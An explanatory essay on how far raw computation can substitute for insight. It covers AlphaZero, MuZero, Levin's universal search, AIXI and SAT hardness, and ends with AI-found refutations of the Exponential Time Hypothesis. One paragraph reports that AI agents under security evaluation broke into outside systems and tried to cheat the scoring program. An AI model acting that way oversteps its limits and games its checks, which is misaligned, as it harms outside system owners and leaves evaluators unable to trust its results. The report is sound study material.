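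AlphaGo Zero's developers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero was also late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things a human beginner learns.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

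AlphaZero is a more general version of the program. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), training a separate network for each game. They used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Program to beat | Time taken to overtake it |
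|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 4 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | Under 2 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours |

In chess this comes to about 1,400 games per second. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play the same total number of games.

Stockfish was a champion chess program that, like Deep Blue, combined fast search with hand-made features. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games, although most were draws. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues compare this to the selective search that Shannon wanted in 1950, except that AlphaZero learned for itself which moves to examine.

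These figures do not show that AlphaZero needed less computation. It evaluated every position with a large neural network, which takes far more arithmetic than adding up hand-made features, and the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware. AlphaZero had also used thousands of chips in training.

Silver and colleagues suggest why tree search and neural networks work well together. A network's evaluation of a position is sometimes badly wrong. Alpha-beta search looks for the single best line, so it may choose a line precisely because the network has overrated the position at its end. AlphaZero averages the network's evaluations of many positions, which tends to cancel out such errors.

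However, Stockfish's developers later combined the two by keeping alpha-beta search and adding a small, fast neural network. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess engine. AlphaZero's more lasting achievement may be its generality. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the best chess and shogi programs had all been specialized, and AlphaZero was the first program to show that a general method could also be strong.

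### Training longer or thinking longer

*Test-time compute* is computation spent on a particular problem after training is finished. A game-playing program can become stronger by training longer or by using more test-time compute to search before each move. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. The board can be any size, and an existing program already played perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 networks in the style of AlphaZero and compared the strongest with perfect play.

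On the 9×9 board, ten times more training allowed a program to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. The extra training is amortised over every later move, so it reduces total computation only if the program plays enough. Suppose the original training took as much computation as playing a million moves. Ten times more training adds the equivalent of nine million moves, and each later move saves about 14/15 of its computation, so the savings exceed the extra training after about 9.6 million moves.

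Jones also found that each tenfold increase in training added about 500 Elo points, so a program with twice the training of its opponent won about two games in three. He points out that if each player simply draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws also wins two times out of three. He wonders whether playing Hex might amount to picking the best from a pool of strategies that grows with computation, but says the match could be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites a study that found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

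Jones looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a network had learned a key idea, and found none. This is weak evidence against insight, because a network that learned many small ideas at different times would also improve smoothly.

Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Perfect play on an 11×11 board would therefore take 49 times as much computation as on a 9×9 board, and on a 19×19 board, the size used in Go, it would take about 280 million times as much if the trend continued. Self-play makes very strong play feasible, but perfect play is still limited by the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described.

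### Strong chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and removed the search. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish spend 0.05 seconds scoring each legal move. This produced 15 billion scores and took the equivalent of about 24 years of running Stockfish on one processor. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. During a game, the transformer scores each legal move once and plays the one with the best score.

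The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memorization cannot explain this, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data. It also solved 95.4% of chess puzzles, about the same as AlphaZero with a 400-simulation search. Evidently, a network can learn in advance much of what a search would find.

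Its Lichess rating against other programs, though, was only 2,299, compared with 2,713 for the Stockfish setting used to train it. Ruoss and colleagues think it may have done worse against programs than against people partly because people resign lost games while programs play on, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The transformer also had trouble finishing winning games because it rated many moves as equally good. In some of these positions the researchers had Stockfish choose among the top moves, so the system did use some search.

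This approach requires a strong player to copy and is unlikely to produce a much better one, a limit that self-play does not have. In the same tests, the best network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero's method, was stronger without search than the transformer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a later design that can recognise a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent cannot break down, without looking ahead. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks beat theirs at a similar size with fewer FLOPs because they were adapted specifically for chess.

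More recently, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied a Leela network called BT4 that plays at grandmaster level using only its move suggestions. Its 5–0 win against a human rated above 2,100 adds little support to that claim, since such a player is far below grandmaster strength. AlphaGo Zero's network lost more than 2,000 rating points without its search, but networks have since become strong enough to play very well on their own.

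### MuZero and OpenAI Five

AlphaZero's search relies on a perfect simulator, which computes the exact position each move will lead to. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, learns its own simulator. One part of its network converts the current board or screen into a list of numbers. Another predicts how a move will change these numbers and what reward it will bring, and a third suggests moves and estimates the final outcome. The tree search runs entirely on these predictions.

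MuZero learns to predict only what it needs to plan well, not the full board or screen. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set records on Atari video games without being given their rules. It still had to practise on the real games to get the results it learned from.

OpenAI Five used self-play to learn a much messier game, Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five each see only part of the map and a match usually lasts more than half an hour. The program beat the world champions in 2019, after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. It used no tree search, so its skill came from training alone. Its developers helped by awarding points for progress during the match, such as collecting gold, and by restricting which characters the teams could use. Self-play can therefore cope with hidden information and long games, but in this case it took a huge amount of practice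 and some human guidance.

### How much did people build in?

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus disputes DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. He points out that DeepMind's programmers supplied the rules, the structure of the board and the tree search. They also used convolution, which suits Go because a pattern of stones usually means the same thing anywhere on the board, and exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. Many of the researchers knew Go well.

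Marcus compares this with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which learned from the screen and the score, with no rules or tree search. He suspects the Atari program would have failed at Go, and concludes that AlphaGo Zero succeeded partly because people had built the right things into it. He also notes that AlphaGo Zero could not have switched to a board of another size without retraining, whereas a person could.

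Very little of what AlphaZero was given about the games was knowledge of how to play them well. Silver and colleagues list all of it: the grid, the rules, a way to encode positions and moves, the typical number of legal moves (used to set how much it explores) and a limit on the length of games. The list doesn't include the fact that a queen is worth more than a pawn, or any advice to protect the king.

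Later results also weaken some of Marcus's examples. AlphaZero did not use the rotations and reflections of the Go board, yet it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Leela's transformers play excellent chess, so convolution was not essential. MuZero handled both Atari and board games without using the rules in its search.

Marcus is still right about tree search, which the programmers designed and MuZero kept. But tree search is an insight into planning in general, and the same version works for chess, shogi and Go. His objection therefore counts strongly against the claim that these programs started from nothing, but much less against the claim that computation replaced expert knowledge of the games.

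He also warned against assuming that the same methods would work outside two-player games where both sides see everything and nothing depends on chance. OpenAI Five used self-play successfully beyond such games, though with a different design.

### Why games suited the method

Tesauro noted that board games are easy to simulate and have clear measures of success. Exact rules matter most when a program looks ahead, because small errors add up. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get a 50-step sequence entirely right only about 60% of the time. MuZero shows that a learned simulator can be good enough in some games, but the rules of chess and Go never change, and MuZero can play endless games to correct its simulator's mistakes.

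A clear score lets a program learn without a teacher. AlphaZero needed only the result of each game, whereas OpenAI's researchers had to decide how many points to give for smaller achievements. These points are useful only if earning them helps the program win.

All these programs also relied on easy resets and practically unlimited repetition. They played terribly early in training, but bad games did no harm and the next one could start immediately. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* notes that for many practical problems, such simulations would take too much computation or the rules are unclear. OpenAI Five got its 45,000 years of practice in about ten months. Doing that in real time would take about 54,000 copies of the task running continuously, and some tasks, such as a negotiation with a real customer, cannot be reset.

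## If computation were unlimited, would insight still be needed?

A computer with unlimited time and memory could choose a perfect chess move without any practice, by playing out all of Shannon's 10<sup>120</sup> games and working backwards from the results. Exhaustive search also works for any other problem whose answers a program can check. To prove a theorem, a program could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and run a proof checker on each one. If the theorem has a proof, the program will eventually find it without using any mathematical knowledge.

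Achille and Soatto (2025) argue in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that when a verifier is available, accuracy is no longer the difficulty and only time matters. The time needed to find an answer by exhaustive search grows exponentially with the answer's length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, a 30-symbol proof is one of about 10<sup>51</sup> possible strings.

### Levin's universal search

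Trying answers one by one is wasteful if some fast method can compute the right answer. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that searches through methods instead. It runs every possible program on the problem and checks each program's output.

The procedure cannot run the programs one after another, because some of them never stop. It runs them all in parallel and gives shorter programs more time. A program that is l bits long gets a share of 2<sup>−l</sup>, so a 10-bit program gets one step in every 1,024 and an 11-bit program gets one in 2,048. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than one.)

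Let A be the best program for the task, with a length of l(A) bits, and let T<sub>A</sub>(x) be the time it needs for a particular problem x. Since A gets one step in every 2<sup>l(A)</sup>, it finishes once the whole search has run for 2<sup>l(A)</sup> times as long as A needs by itself. Ignoring the time for checking answers and switching between programs, the search therefore takes

T<sub>U</sub>(x) ≤ 2<sup>l(A)</sup> · T<sub>A</sub>(x)

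The multiplier depends on the length of A but not on the problem x, so it stays the same as the problems get larger. Universal search can factor numbers, for example, because multiplication checks any answer. Its running time grows no faster than that of the best possible factoring method, even if nobody has discovered that method yet, so in this sense the search needs no insight.

The multiplier makes universal search useless in practice. If the best solver is 100 bits long and takes one second, universal search may take 2<sup>100</sup> seconds, or about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years. A 100-bit program is very short, about the length of 13 characters of ordinary text. If computing became ten times cheaper every five years, each extra bit in the solver would add a year and a half to the wait for an affordable search, and finding a solver of 1,000 characters would become affordable after about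 12,000 years.

### What experience is worth

Ray Solomonoff, who studied universal search as a model of machine learning, pointed out in 1985 that experience can reduce the multiplier. Programs for different tasks often have parts in common, such as a routine for sorting a list. If the search has a short name for each common part, programs that use those parts become shorter and get more time. If earlier experience supplies 80 of the 100 bits in the example, 20 remain, and the search takes at most 2<sup>20</sup> seconds, or about 12 days.

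Achille and Soatto extend this idea to language models that reason in steps before answering. In place of a program they consider a trace h, meaning a written chain of reasoning that leads to the solution. They measure its length in bits by how unlikely the model is to produce it, so a trace with a probability of one in 2<sup>100</sup> counts as 100 bits. If ℓ(h) is this number and T(h) is the number of steps in the trace, the search takes 2<sup>ℓ(h)</sup> · T(h). Training on past data D changes ℓ(h) to ℓ(h|D). Dividing the old time by the new one gives

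log<sub>2</sub>(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D) = I(h : D)

Here I(h : D) is the algorithmic information that the data and the solution share, which is the number of bits by which knowing the data shortens a description of the solution. With the best possible compression, it determines the greatest speed-up learning can achieve. In the example it is 80 bits. A hint with ten relevant bits likewise makes the search about a thousand times faster.

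Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this theorem follows by simple algebra once they define time the right way. Their definition has to account for lucky guesses. Suppose a program must find the one string of n bits that passes a test. If it guesses the first k bits at random and tries every ending, it needs only 2<sup>n−k</sup> tests, but the guess has only a 1 in 2<sup>k</sup> chance of being right. They divide the running time by the probability of success, which gives 2<sup>n</sup> with or without the guess.

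A language model can try to solve a problem by producing traces one at a time and running each to its end. If rare traces are extremely long, the average time can be infinite even though a short solution exists. A better procedure divides time among several unfinished attempts, as Levin's search does.

A further theorem limits how much learning can help. The logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the complexity of the process that generates the tasks, measured as the length of the shortest program that describes it. If that program is 50 bits long, no amount of past data can speed up the search by much more than 2<sup>50</sup>. Learning therefore helps most in a complicated world where the same facts and methods recur, although people usually expect a simple world to be easier to learn from. Human writing seems to be like this, since the information that two long stretches of text share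 grows roughly as the 0.8th power of their length.

The two researchers use this growth rate to calculate that, for traces of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a model needs about 100,000 tokens of training text. They call this realistic for adapting an existing model but a clear underestimate for training one from scratch. The theory is more useful for explaining why experience saves time than for predicting how much experience a real system will need.

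### Getting the right answers without learning

Suppose developers reward a system only for correct answers and let it compute without a time limit. Universal search would earn the full reward, and training could not improve on it. Achille and Soatto conclude that a system under no time pressure need not learn anything, while a system with a deadline has to learn enough to meet it. For example, if a search without experience takes 2<sup>100</sup> seconds, meeting a deadline of 2<sup>20</sup> seconds requires 80 bits of relevant information. A deadline of 2<sup>60</sup> seconds requires 40 bits, and one of 2<sup>100</sup> seconds requires none.

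They warn that larger models with more time to compute could therefore become "savants", which score well by exhaustive search but learn little that helps with other tasks. They propose penalising time during training, and say that developers of many current reasoning models already do something similar.

This argument shows that a savant could get a perfect score, but not that training tends to produce one. The curve of learning first rising and then falling illustrates an expectation and isn't based on measurements from real models. The argument's own formula also suggests that the danger is far off for hard tasks. Doubling the time budget removes the need for one bit of learning, so a thousand times more computation replaces only about ten bits.

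### Answers that are hard to check

All these results assume a verifier, a restriction that Achille and Soatto call "admittedly narrow". A computer with unlimited power could write every possible business plan, but it would still need a way to tell which would succeed.

Part of an answer can be easy to check while the rest takes great effort. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a short round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in 2003. Anyone with the data could add up the distances to confirm its length of 855,597 units. By June of that year, researchers had proved that no trip could be more than 69 units shorter. Proving that his was the shortest took until May 2004, and the whole computation used about 85 years of processor time.

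There are about 10<sup>98,992</sup> possible round trips through that many places, too many for the researchers to check individually. They must have ruled out nearly all of these trips in large groups, which requires knowing how routes are structured.

Many tasks have a score instead of a right answer, and a program can rarely verify that its best score so far is the highest possible. It could keep searching if computation were unlimited. Otherwise, it should make another attempt only if the expected improvement justifies the computation required, and it has to learn to predict both.

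If the verifier is faulty, a more persistent search is more likely to find its faults. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, discusses an investigation into OpenAI agents that broke into outside computer systems in July 2026 during security evaluations. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat the scoring program had usually been given an impossible task by mistake, so extra effort could succeed only by fooling the scorer.

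### Grind and grasp

Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wants comparisons of AI systems to account for how much work the systems do. He defines a system's *grasp* of a task as the performance it can reach at each work budget, given a fixed amount of outside information. He fixes the information because a hint can replace a great deal of work. One system has a better grasp than another if it can match all of the other's results with no more work and some of them with less. A system with a poor grasp may still succeed through *grind*, which means doing a lot of work.

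AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search are two points on the same grasp profile. More search moves the program along it, while more training can improve the profile itself.

Sunehag also distinguishes the length of a thing's description from the work needed to compute it. Its *computational depth* is the least work needed to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible. A chess endgame table, which lists the result of every position with a few pieces left, has a short description because the rules of chess determine all of it, but it is deep because computing it takes a lot of work. A million random bits have no short description, but they are shallow because a program that contains them can print them immediately. Very short programs can therefore produce results that look complicated and take a lot of work to reach.

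Storing earlier results can turn a long computation into a short one. Once someone has computed the endgame table, a chess program only needs to look up the position. A proof that a machine finds by brute-force search can help mathematicians in a similar way, but only if it contains ideas they can reuse.

Hashlife, Bill Gosper's method for running Conway's Game of Life, applies this to a simulation. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The obvious program updates every cell at every step.

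Hashlife stores square blocks of cells together with what their centres will become. A cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step, so an 8×8 block determines what its central 4×4 block will look like two steps later, whatever lies outside. Whenever a block recurs anywhere on the grid, the program looks up the result. A block twice as wide lets it jump twice as far ahead. The program can skip enormous numbers of steps on patterns with a lot of repetition, but it has little to look up on others. Gosper's insight was that the rules are local and that blocks recur, and he could use it without knowing what any particular pattern would do.

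### AIXI

Levin's search solves problems one at a time. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is an ideal agent that acts in a world it knows nothing about and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind with Hutter among its authors, describe how it works:

1. AIXI starts with every world that a computer program could simulate. Simpler worlds get more weight, so a world whose shortest program is ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times as likely.
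2. After each observation, it raises the weight of worlds that predicted the observation well and lowers the weight of the others.
3. It works out the long-term reward it can expect from each possible action, averaged over all the worlds by weight, and takes the best one.

No other agent can expect a higher reward on this average, although another may do better in a particular world. AIXI needs no programmer to tell it about physics or chess, but it does need observations. If two possible worlds would have looked exactly the same so far, no amount of computation can reveal which one is real.

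Nobody can build AIXI, even with a computer of unlimited speed. To weigh the possible worlds correctly, AIXI would have to compute what every program will output, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine whether a given program will stop. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, for example running forever if H predicts that D will stop. H would then be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

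Programmers can approximate AIXI by running more of the candidate programs for longer. One version, AIXI<sup>tl</sup>, considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. There are about 2<sup>l</sup> such programs, so every decision takes about t × 2<sup>l</sup> steps, which grows exponentially with l, as in universal search. Genewein and colleagues consider brute-force approximations more interesting in theory than in practice. They also mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to usefulness in the real world.

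### Questions that more computing cannot settle, and questions that only take time

Turing's proof also limits what enumeration can do. A program that searches for a proof of a statement will find one if it exists. If none exists, the program may run forever, and its users may never learn whether to stop it. Extra speed does not help, because the search may still be unfinished after any finite number of steps.

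NP-hard problems are different because time is the only obstacle to solving them. In 3-SAT, a well-known example, the task is to set n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>n</sup> tests and always gives the right answer. With 300 variables that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> tests, and a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more variables in the same time. Nobody knows a method that always solves 3-SAT within a fixed power of the problem's size, and nobody has proved that there isn't one.

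Growth slightly below exponential seems possible, since *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) says it is safe to assume that a proof announced by OpenAI has refuted the exponential time hypothesis. If the new algorithm is correct, Levin's search has matched its rate of growth since 1973 on every formula that has a solution, but the search's multiplier is so large that nobody could have noticed. Even when insight does not improve on the rate of growth of Levin's search, it can show that a fast method exists and let people use it without the multiplier.

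These limits also describe the hardest cases. The Swedish round trip is an instance of an NP-hard problem, but researchers solved it exactly despite its size.

### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no way to predict its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. He studied rows of black and white cells in which a simple rule determines each row from the one above.

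Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. When the pattern starts from a single black cell, a shortcut gives the colour of any later cell directly. The cell x places to the right of the centre after n steps is black if k = (n + x)/2 is a whole number and n, written in binary, has a 1 in every place where k does. Otherwise, it is white. For a cell in the millionth row, this means comparing about 20 binary digits instead of computing a million rows.

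Rule 30 is barely more complicated. If the cell diagonally above to the left is white, the new cell becomes black when at least one of the other two cells above it is black. If that cell is black, the new cell becomes black only when the other two are both white. When the pattern starts from a single black cell, the colours down the middle look random, and Wolfram believes no comparable shortcut exists. If he is right, no insight can replace simulating the rule step by step.

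Failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there is none, and Hashlife shows that even a complicated process may allow partial ones. But some tasks provably require a minimum amount of computation. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved results that imply, for example, that some problems of size n can be solved by a known method in about n<sup>3</sup> steps but not by any method in n<sup>2</sup>. The computation needed to predict a physical process also depends on how much detail the question requires. Engineers can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

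### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem for search, which seems to rule out any generally good method. For example, if each of four closed boxes may or may not contain a prize, there are 16 possible arrangements. Whichever box a player opens first contains a prize in eight of them. In the other eight, any box the player opens next contains a prize in four. The third box has the first prize in two of the remaining four arrangements, the fourth box has it in one, and in the last arrangement all the boxes are empty. So when all the arrangements are equally likely, every strategy that never reopens a box has the same chance of finding a prize within a given number of tries. The theorem extends this result to search problems of any size.

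The usual objection is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. With a large number of boxes, fewer than one arrangement in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a complete list of the contents, so almost all the arrangements the theorem averages over lack any pattern. Real tasks usually have patterns. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and a good move in one chess position is often good in similar positions. A method that exploits such patterns can do better on these tasks, but will then do worse on tasks that hardly ever come up.

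Universal search doesn't contradict the theorem either. If a prize is in one of a million boxes and nothing suggests where, naming the right box takes about 20 bits. The multiplier is then 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, so the search has no advantage over opening all the boxes.

However, experience is not useful just because solutions are simple. Achille and Soatto consider solutions drawn independently from the distribution that AIXI uses, which favours simple ones. Such solutions almost never share much information, so past solutions hardly speed up the search for new ones. Experience helps when different tasks also need the same facts and methods.

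### How much insight can computation replace?

A billion computers, each running a billion steps per second for 32,000 years, would perform about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, or roughly 2<sup>100</sup>. Even at one step per attempt, blind search on this scale could replace only about 100 bits of knowledge about the solution. Having a million equally good solutions would reduce the knowledge needed by only about 20 bits.

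Partial feedback can make a search much shorter. Someone guessing a 100-bit code may need 2<sup>100</sup> attempts if they learn only whether the entire code is right. If a checker reports on each bit separately, 100 tests are enough. Chess programs similarly use rough scores for unfinished games, although these scores are much less reliable. According to Genewein and colleagues, simply giving brute-force search more computation fails in almost every realistic domain, and the breakthroughs come from making the search more efficient.

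With unlimited time, nobody would need insight to find an answer that a computer can check. But almost every practical question has a deadline, and insight can make it possible to answer in time.

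## Can anyone tell in advance how much computation a problem will need?

It is sometimes easy to tell in advance how much computation a problem will need. The number of steps in a long multiplication, for example, depends only on how many digits the numbers have. But no single method can work out a time limit for every program. If a method could give the longest that any program might run before stopping, assuming it stops at all, one could run the program for that long and, if it was still going, conclude that it would run forever. Turing proved that no method can determine whether every program stops, which is known as the halting problem.

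Even very small programs are unpredictable. Turing machines are simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A two-symbol machine with four internal states that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops takes at most 107 steps. With five states, the maximum is 47,176,870, as an online collaboration proved in 2024. With six states, researchers have found a machine that runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on) before it stops.

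The lengths of proofs are just as unpredictable. If a program stops, a complete record of its run proves that it does. Suppose a computable formula could use the length of any theorem to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. To decide whether a program stops, one could check every string up to that limit for a proof that it stops. If none of them was a proof, the program would run forever. This would again solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so for every such formula there must be some theorem whose shortest proof is longer than the limit.

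These results rule out a forecast that works for every problem, but not forecasts for narrower classes of problems. Complexity theorists try to make such forecasts by working out how the time a problem needs grows with its size. They have struggled to prove that problems are hard, and Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes meta-complexity, a field that studies why. Some problems have also turned out to be easier than anyone had been able to prove. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. In 2002, three researchers in Kanpur, India, finally proved that a method exists whose time always grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits.

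### Where satisfiability problems become hard

Researchers have measured difficulty especially closely in 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of true-or-false conditions. In 1991 Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor suggested that the hard cases of many such problems cluster around a critical value of some measurable quantity. The following year, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque tested 3-SAT formulas in which each condition, or clause, involved three variables picked at random, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". They varied the number of clauses and counted the steps a standard backtracking program took. The typical number of steps was low with few clauses, peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable and then fell. Later researchers put the critical ratio near 4.27.

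At the critical ratio of clauses to variables, about half the formulas have a solution. With far fewer clauses there are many solutions, and the program soon finds one. With far more clauses, almost any wrong choice soon breaks one, so the program can back up early. Near the critical ratio, the program may set most of the variables before a wrong early choice breaks a clause.

A natural estimate of this ratio, based on the average number of solutions, is too high. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2<sup>n</sup> × (7/8)<sup>m</sup> solutions on average, which falls below one at 5.19 clauses per variable. At a ratio of 4.27, formulas with 100 variables still have about 200,000 solutions on average. Roughly half of them have none, but the others have enough to raise the average.

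The ratio is a poor guide outside random formulas. Some formulas from chip design have millions of variables and are still easy, because solvers can exploit the structure of their clauses. Difficulty also depends on the method. Survey propagation, which physicists introduced in 2002, could find solutions to random formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables at ratios close to the critical one, where backtracking programs failed.

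Conjectures about the hardest cases can be wrong too. All known algorithms for k-SAT, the version with up to k variables per clause, gain less over brute force as k grows. Some researchers conjectured that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, and others conjectured that random formulas near the critical ratio were hard. In *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Vyas and Williams proved the first conjecture false for random formulas.

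### Heavy tails and restarts

Even the same formula can take very different amounts of time to solve. In the late 1990s Carla Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran a randomised solver many times on the same problem, varying only which option it tried first when several looked equally good. Some runs finished almost at once, while others were still going when the researchers stopped them. If a solver makes a bad choice early, it may have to search an enormous number of dead ends before it reverses that choice.

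Gomes and Selman described such run times as heavy-tailed. The chance that a run lasts longer than t steps falls only as a power of t, t<sup>−α</sup>. If α is 1/2, the median run takes 4 steps, but one in ten takes more than 100 and one in a hundred more than 10,000. The average is infinite in theory, and finite but huge in practice because exhaustive search eventually ends. A run that has already lasted t steps has only a 29% chance of finishing before 2t, however large t is, so the likely remaining wait grows with the time already spent.

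The remedy is to give up early and start again. Suppose a run ends within a second 10% of the time and otherwise takes a year, so the average is about 330 days. If the solver restarts every second with new random choices, it needs ten attempts on average, or about 10 seconds. The chance that it is still running after a minute is 0.9<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.2%.

In practice nobody knows the best time to restart. In 1993 Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proposed a schedule that works without knowing it. The time limits for successive runs are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. They proved that the schedule's expected time exceeds that of the best possible schedule by at most a logarithmic factor. In the example, if the limits are in seconds, the first ten runs take at most 16 seconds. If they are in milliseconds, most runs are too short to succeed, but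 the first 78 seconds or so still include ten runs of at least a second.

Restarts help only if the delay is due to bad luck. If every run takes a year, a solver that restarts every second will never finish.

### Predicting run times from examples

A computer can learn to estimate run times for familiar kinds of problem, although no equation can forecast every run time. Kevin Leyton-Brown and colleagues developed "empirical hardness models" for this purpose. They describe each logical formula by many measurements, such as its ratio of clauses to variables and how far a solver gets in a brief trial run. They then train a model on formulas that a solver has already completed, so that it can predict the full run time from these measurements.

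These models predict running time fairly well. In a large comparison published in 2014, Frank Hutter and colleagues found that the best model was typically off by a factor of about three on a mixed set of formulas from solver competitions. That is much too rough for precise scheduling, but good enough to tell a job of seconds from one of hours. The program SATzilla used such predictions to choose a solver for each formula, and won several medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. But predictions are less reliable on new kinds of formula, and formulas that no solver has finished can't serve as complete training examples.

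### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a limit on every possible method for 3-SAT, including those nobody has thought of. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the claim that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT on n variables in O(2<sup>εn</sup>) time. (The O means that constant multipliers don't count.) Known methods already beat trying all 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. The best proven guarantees before October 2026 were around 1.307<sup>n</sup>, or 2<sup>0.386n</sup>. If the hypothesis is true, researchers might still lower 0.386, but never as far as ε.

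According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, a refutation requires, for every positive ε, however small, a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in about 2<sup>εn</sup> time. The algorithm can differ for each ε, but a single algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n is enough.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an algorithm of this kind. Hours later Anthropic, a rival AI company, published a separate disproof, which it credits to a Claude research model. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) relays the companies' accounts that both models made their discoveries on 16 October, Anthropic's without human input. Both algorithms count the solutions of a formula in time

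2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

Dividing this exponent by n gives log log n / √log n, up to a constant, which eventually drops below any positive ε, but extremely slowly.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates one of OpenAI's two methods with three on/off switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. If the rules shared no switches, one could count the settings that obey each rule separately and multiply the two counts. That doesn't work here because both rules involve switch 2. In a hard formula, rules share switches like this throughout.

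The algorithm cuts the link gradually. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 with a blend, (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3, so the count becomes 5 − 2T. When T is 1, the second rule mentions only switch 3, and the puzzle splits into two parts, one with three good settings and the other with one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The count rises by 2 as T goes from 1 back to 0, so the original puzzle has 3 + 2 = 5 good settings. With more switches, the line becomes a curve, which the algorithm reconstructs from the counts at several values of T. Most of the difficulty is in doing this for a densely linked formula without losing the time saved by splitting it. This would count as algorithmic insight if a person had found it.

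### Who is checking the disproof

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are leading an independent review of OpenAI's proof. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the three warned that their participation is not certification, and OpenAI agreed to publish all its raw data at their request. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a mathematical advisory panel set up by OpenAI had earlier recommended against giving selected people early access, partly because it lets a company borrow their reputations.

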